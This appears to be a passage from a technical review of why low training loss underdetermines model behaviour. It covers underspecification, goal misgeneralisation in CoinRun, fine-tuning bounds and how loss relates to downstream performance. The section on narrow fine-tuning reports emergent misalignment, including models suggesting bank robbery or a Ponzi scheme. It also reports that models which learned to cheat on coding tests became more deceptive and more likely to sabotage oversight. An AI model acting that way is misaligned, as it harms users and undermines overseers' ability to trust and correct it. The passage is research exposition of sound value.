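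2. Build a second distribution q that differs from p only after prompts made of n examples and a question. If p gives its two most probable answers the probabilities a₁ and a₂, then q gives them (a₁ + a₂)/2 − δ/2 and (a₁ + a₂)/2 + δ/2, where δ is tiny. The most probable answer under q is now wrong.
3. Only texts with this form contribute to the KL divergence from p to q. Their contribution is at most their total probability times log(2/(1 − δ)), which is about 0.7.
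4. That total probability is at most cⁿ for some c below 1, so the divergence shrinks exponentially as n grows.

For example, q might replace probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 with 0.47 and 0.48. With c = 0.1 and ten examples, the divergence is below 0.0000000001 nats. A model that matched q would therefore have almost the lowest possible population loss, yet its top answer to every such prompt would be wrong. The proof shows only that such a model exists. That model would be strange, since q differs from p only after exactly n examples. Real language models do learn in context, and Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to the models' inductive biases, the preferences built into the architecture and training procedure.

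If D never produces a prompt, the population loss does not depend on how the model completes it. Reizinger and colleagues tested this case with a small transformer trained on strings such as aaabbb, in which a's are followed by an equal number of b's. They then gave it eight-letter prompts that cannot begin a valid string, such as those with an a after a b. A completion cannot fix the order of the letters in these prompts, but it can still make the numbers of a's and b's equal. They also trained two other versions with extra examples of such prompts, one with completions that made the numbers equal and one with completions that did not.

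| Training | Validation loss | Completions with equal numbers of a's and b's |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With extra unbalanced examples | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With extra balanced examples | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses differ slightly, and the model that balances the letters most often has the lowest loss. But the differences from ordinary training are 0.0008 and 0.0016, and the standard deviation across ordinary runs is 0.0011. The share of balanced completions also ranged from 34% to 63% across ordinary runs.

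Two models that compute the same function can diverge when training resumes. A network that multiplies its input x by a and then by b returns x when a = b = 1 and also when a = 2 and b = 0.5. If the new target is 2x and the loss is (ab − 2)², one gradient step of size 0.05 changes ab from 1 to 1.21 at the first starting point and to 1.435 at the second.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found differences of this kind in language models. They generated simplified text for which they could calculate the true probability of each hidden word, and hence the lowest possible loss. Continuing to train after the loss had levelled off improved the models' accuracy on classification tasks, and larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Implicit bias selects among minima of the empirical loss when a network fits its training set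 exactly, but here it selected among minima of the population loss. Liu and colleagues could not test this on real text, because getting a model close to the lowest possible loss would take too much computation.

### Shortcuts that fail after training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good held-out performance. One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/T, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and T is the average number of days a person is infectious. The early data determine this difference but hardly constrain β and T separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and T = 10 and when β = 0.7 and T =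 2, but the model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and 4.5% in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on ImageNet with identical settings except for the random seed. Their accuracy on the ordinary validation images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of those images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. A larger model, first trained on 300 million other images, averaged 55.5% on the pixelated copies, but its accuracy still varied about eight times as much between runs on those copies as on the ordinary images.

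In the epidemic example, the problem is underspecification, because L does not distinguish the right model from the wrong one. A different problem arises when the training data conflict with the intended use, so that minimising L selects the wrong model. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks help predict cancer in the training data, so the model with the lowest population loss uses them and fails on unmarked skin.

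A model can also remain skilful after a shift while pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct throughout, but in training, running to the end earned the same reward as seeking the coin.

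Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. An agent that misses every misplaced coin then loses 0.2 points on average, which was evidently enough for training to correct. If only one level in a billion had a misplaced coin, the loss would be 0.00000001 points. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore replaces the average with the worst case. Its method minimises the largest regret over the possible environments, where regret is how far an agent's expected reward falls short of the best achievable. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In experiments with simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, but they did not always find the solution the theory describes.

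### Narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a small, specialised data set creates an especially large difference between training and use. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after fine-tuning on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model.

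Fine-tuning has its own population loss, which covers only requests like those in the fine-tuning data. A model that writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless could have the same loss as one that has become malicious in general. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for models that learn a narrow harmful behaviour and stay harmless otherwise. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. No run combined an equal or lower training loss with meaningfully better behaviour on other questions. In most of their experiments, which also covered other models and data sets, a lower loss on the narrow data went with more misalignment elsewhere. They cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that training reaches general misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment.

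The preference for the general solution seems to come partly from pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened components related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Artificially strengthening single components in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to these components and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

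The damage can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. They also found that models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, although they did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Fine-tuning on good data involves both sampling error and distribution shift, and a change that reduces one can increase the other. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, separate the two with a PAC-Bayes bound. For a loss between 0 and C, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fine-tuned model's average loss on the test distribution is at most

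training loss + C√((KL + log(1/δ) + 2.5 log n + 8)/(2n − 1)) + C × TV.

KL measures how far fine-tuning has moved the distribution over parameters from the base model's. TV is the total variation distance between the test and training distributions. The square-root term bounds the generalisation gap, and the last term bounds what the paper calls the extrapolation gap.

They tested the idea on generated arithmetic problems, with difficulty measured by the number of operations needed. The base model had been trained on problems with two to eight operations, and the test problems had two to 20. When the fine-tuning problems were fairly easy, the model improved on easy test problems and got worse on hard ones. When the fine-tuning problems were very hard and too few, it got worse at every level. The best difficulty was therefore between these extremes, and it rose with the amount of data. Results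 on real mathematics problems fitted this pattern. Removing the 10% of examples with the longest solutions helped when the training set was small and hurt when it was large.

These tests at separate levels support the explanation better than the bound does. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not imply that harder data increase the KL term. The TV term does not explain the pattern either. The test set is spread evenly over 19 levels, so a training set from any single level has a total variation distance of 18/19 from the test set.

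### From the loss to what the designers want

A language model with the lowest possible loss would reproduce the distribution of its training text exactly. If 30% of the texts containing a certain question follow it with a wrong answer, this model would answer wrongly 30% of the time. A model that always answered correctly would have a higher loss. The log loss also doesn't account for the consequences of an error. An improbable digit in a drug dose adds the same loss as an equally improbable synonym.

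Many models can have nearly the same loss but differ in how useful they are. Reizinger and colleagues point out that this may help designers when the training objective does not describe how people will use the model, provided that training tends to reach the useful models.

For some purposes, what matters is coverage, which measures how much probability a model gives to good answers. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that coverage determines whether a model can succeed with methods such as best-of-N, in which the model produces many answers and a checker picks the best. Suppose model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 on every problem, while model B gives it 0.9 on nine problems out of ten and one in a billion on the rest. B has the lower average log loss, 2.17 against 3.91. With 500 attempts per problem and a perfect checker, A solves more than 99.9% of the problems and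 B solves 90%. The paper proves that training on next-token prediction tends to improve coverage too, and that coverage generalises faster than the log loss.

A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends only on which option it ranks highest. Suppose further training raises its loss on the right option from 2.0 to 2.5 and its loss on the best wrong option from 1.9 to 3.0. The model has become worse at predicting the text of the right answer, but it now chooses that answer. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) offers this explanation for why some ordinary language models kept improving on other tasks after their validation loss had begun to rise. So when a model trains on repeated data, the epoch with the lowest validation loss may not have the best test scores.

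### Broad training data

Distribution shift may matter less for models trained on very broad data. Trillions of tokens of text include medical questions, contracts, jokes and code in many languages, so many inputs that would be rare or missing in a narrow data set are ordinary draws from D. For these inputs the ratio r is moderate, and a low population loss does limit the model's errors. However, the training data has to vary in the same respects as the inputs the model will meet in use. The CoinRun training levels varied in many ways, but not in the coin's position.

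Lower pretraining loss has also tended to go with better performance on other tasks. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that a simple curve connects a model's training loss to its loss on other data:

loss on the other data ≈ K × (training loss − E₁)^κ + E₂,

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on that data can reach on each distribution, and K and κ are fitted constants. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined more than 6,000 saved models from different training runs. Changing the architecture, the size or the optimiser hardly moved the curve, while changing the pretraining data moved it substantially. Two models trained on the same data to a similar loss should therefore do about equally well on other tasks.

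More recent results are mostly consistent with this. Kim and colleagues chose their training recipes by validation loss alone, and when they ran three benchmarks at the end, the errors followed trends similar to those in the loss. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data, all fell on a single curve of average task performance against validation loss. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that all seven models with a lower validation loss than the baseline also had a higher average accuracy, although ranking them by loss did not give exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

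The relationship between loss and performance is much weaker for individual tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, performance was noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or got worse as the loss fell. Changing the validation text could even reverse which of two pretraining datasets appeared better for a task.

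A model with slightly lower loss can also do worse on other tasks or after fine-tuning. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two models trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 wide layers and one with 256 narrow layers. The wider model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on other tasks. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), which compares models that differed only in weight decay, the model with the lower validation loss sometimes did worse after fine-tuning.

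Much of the favourable evidence comes from results averaged over several tasks, for models whose losses vary widely. It supports using the loss to guide pretraining, but it does not show how a model will behave on a particular kind of input. Broad data also contain behaviour that designers do not want. Vetter and colleagues found stories about villains in a pretraining collection, and a model with a lower population loss would predict such characters' words more accurately.
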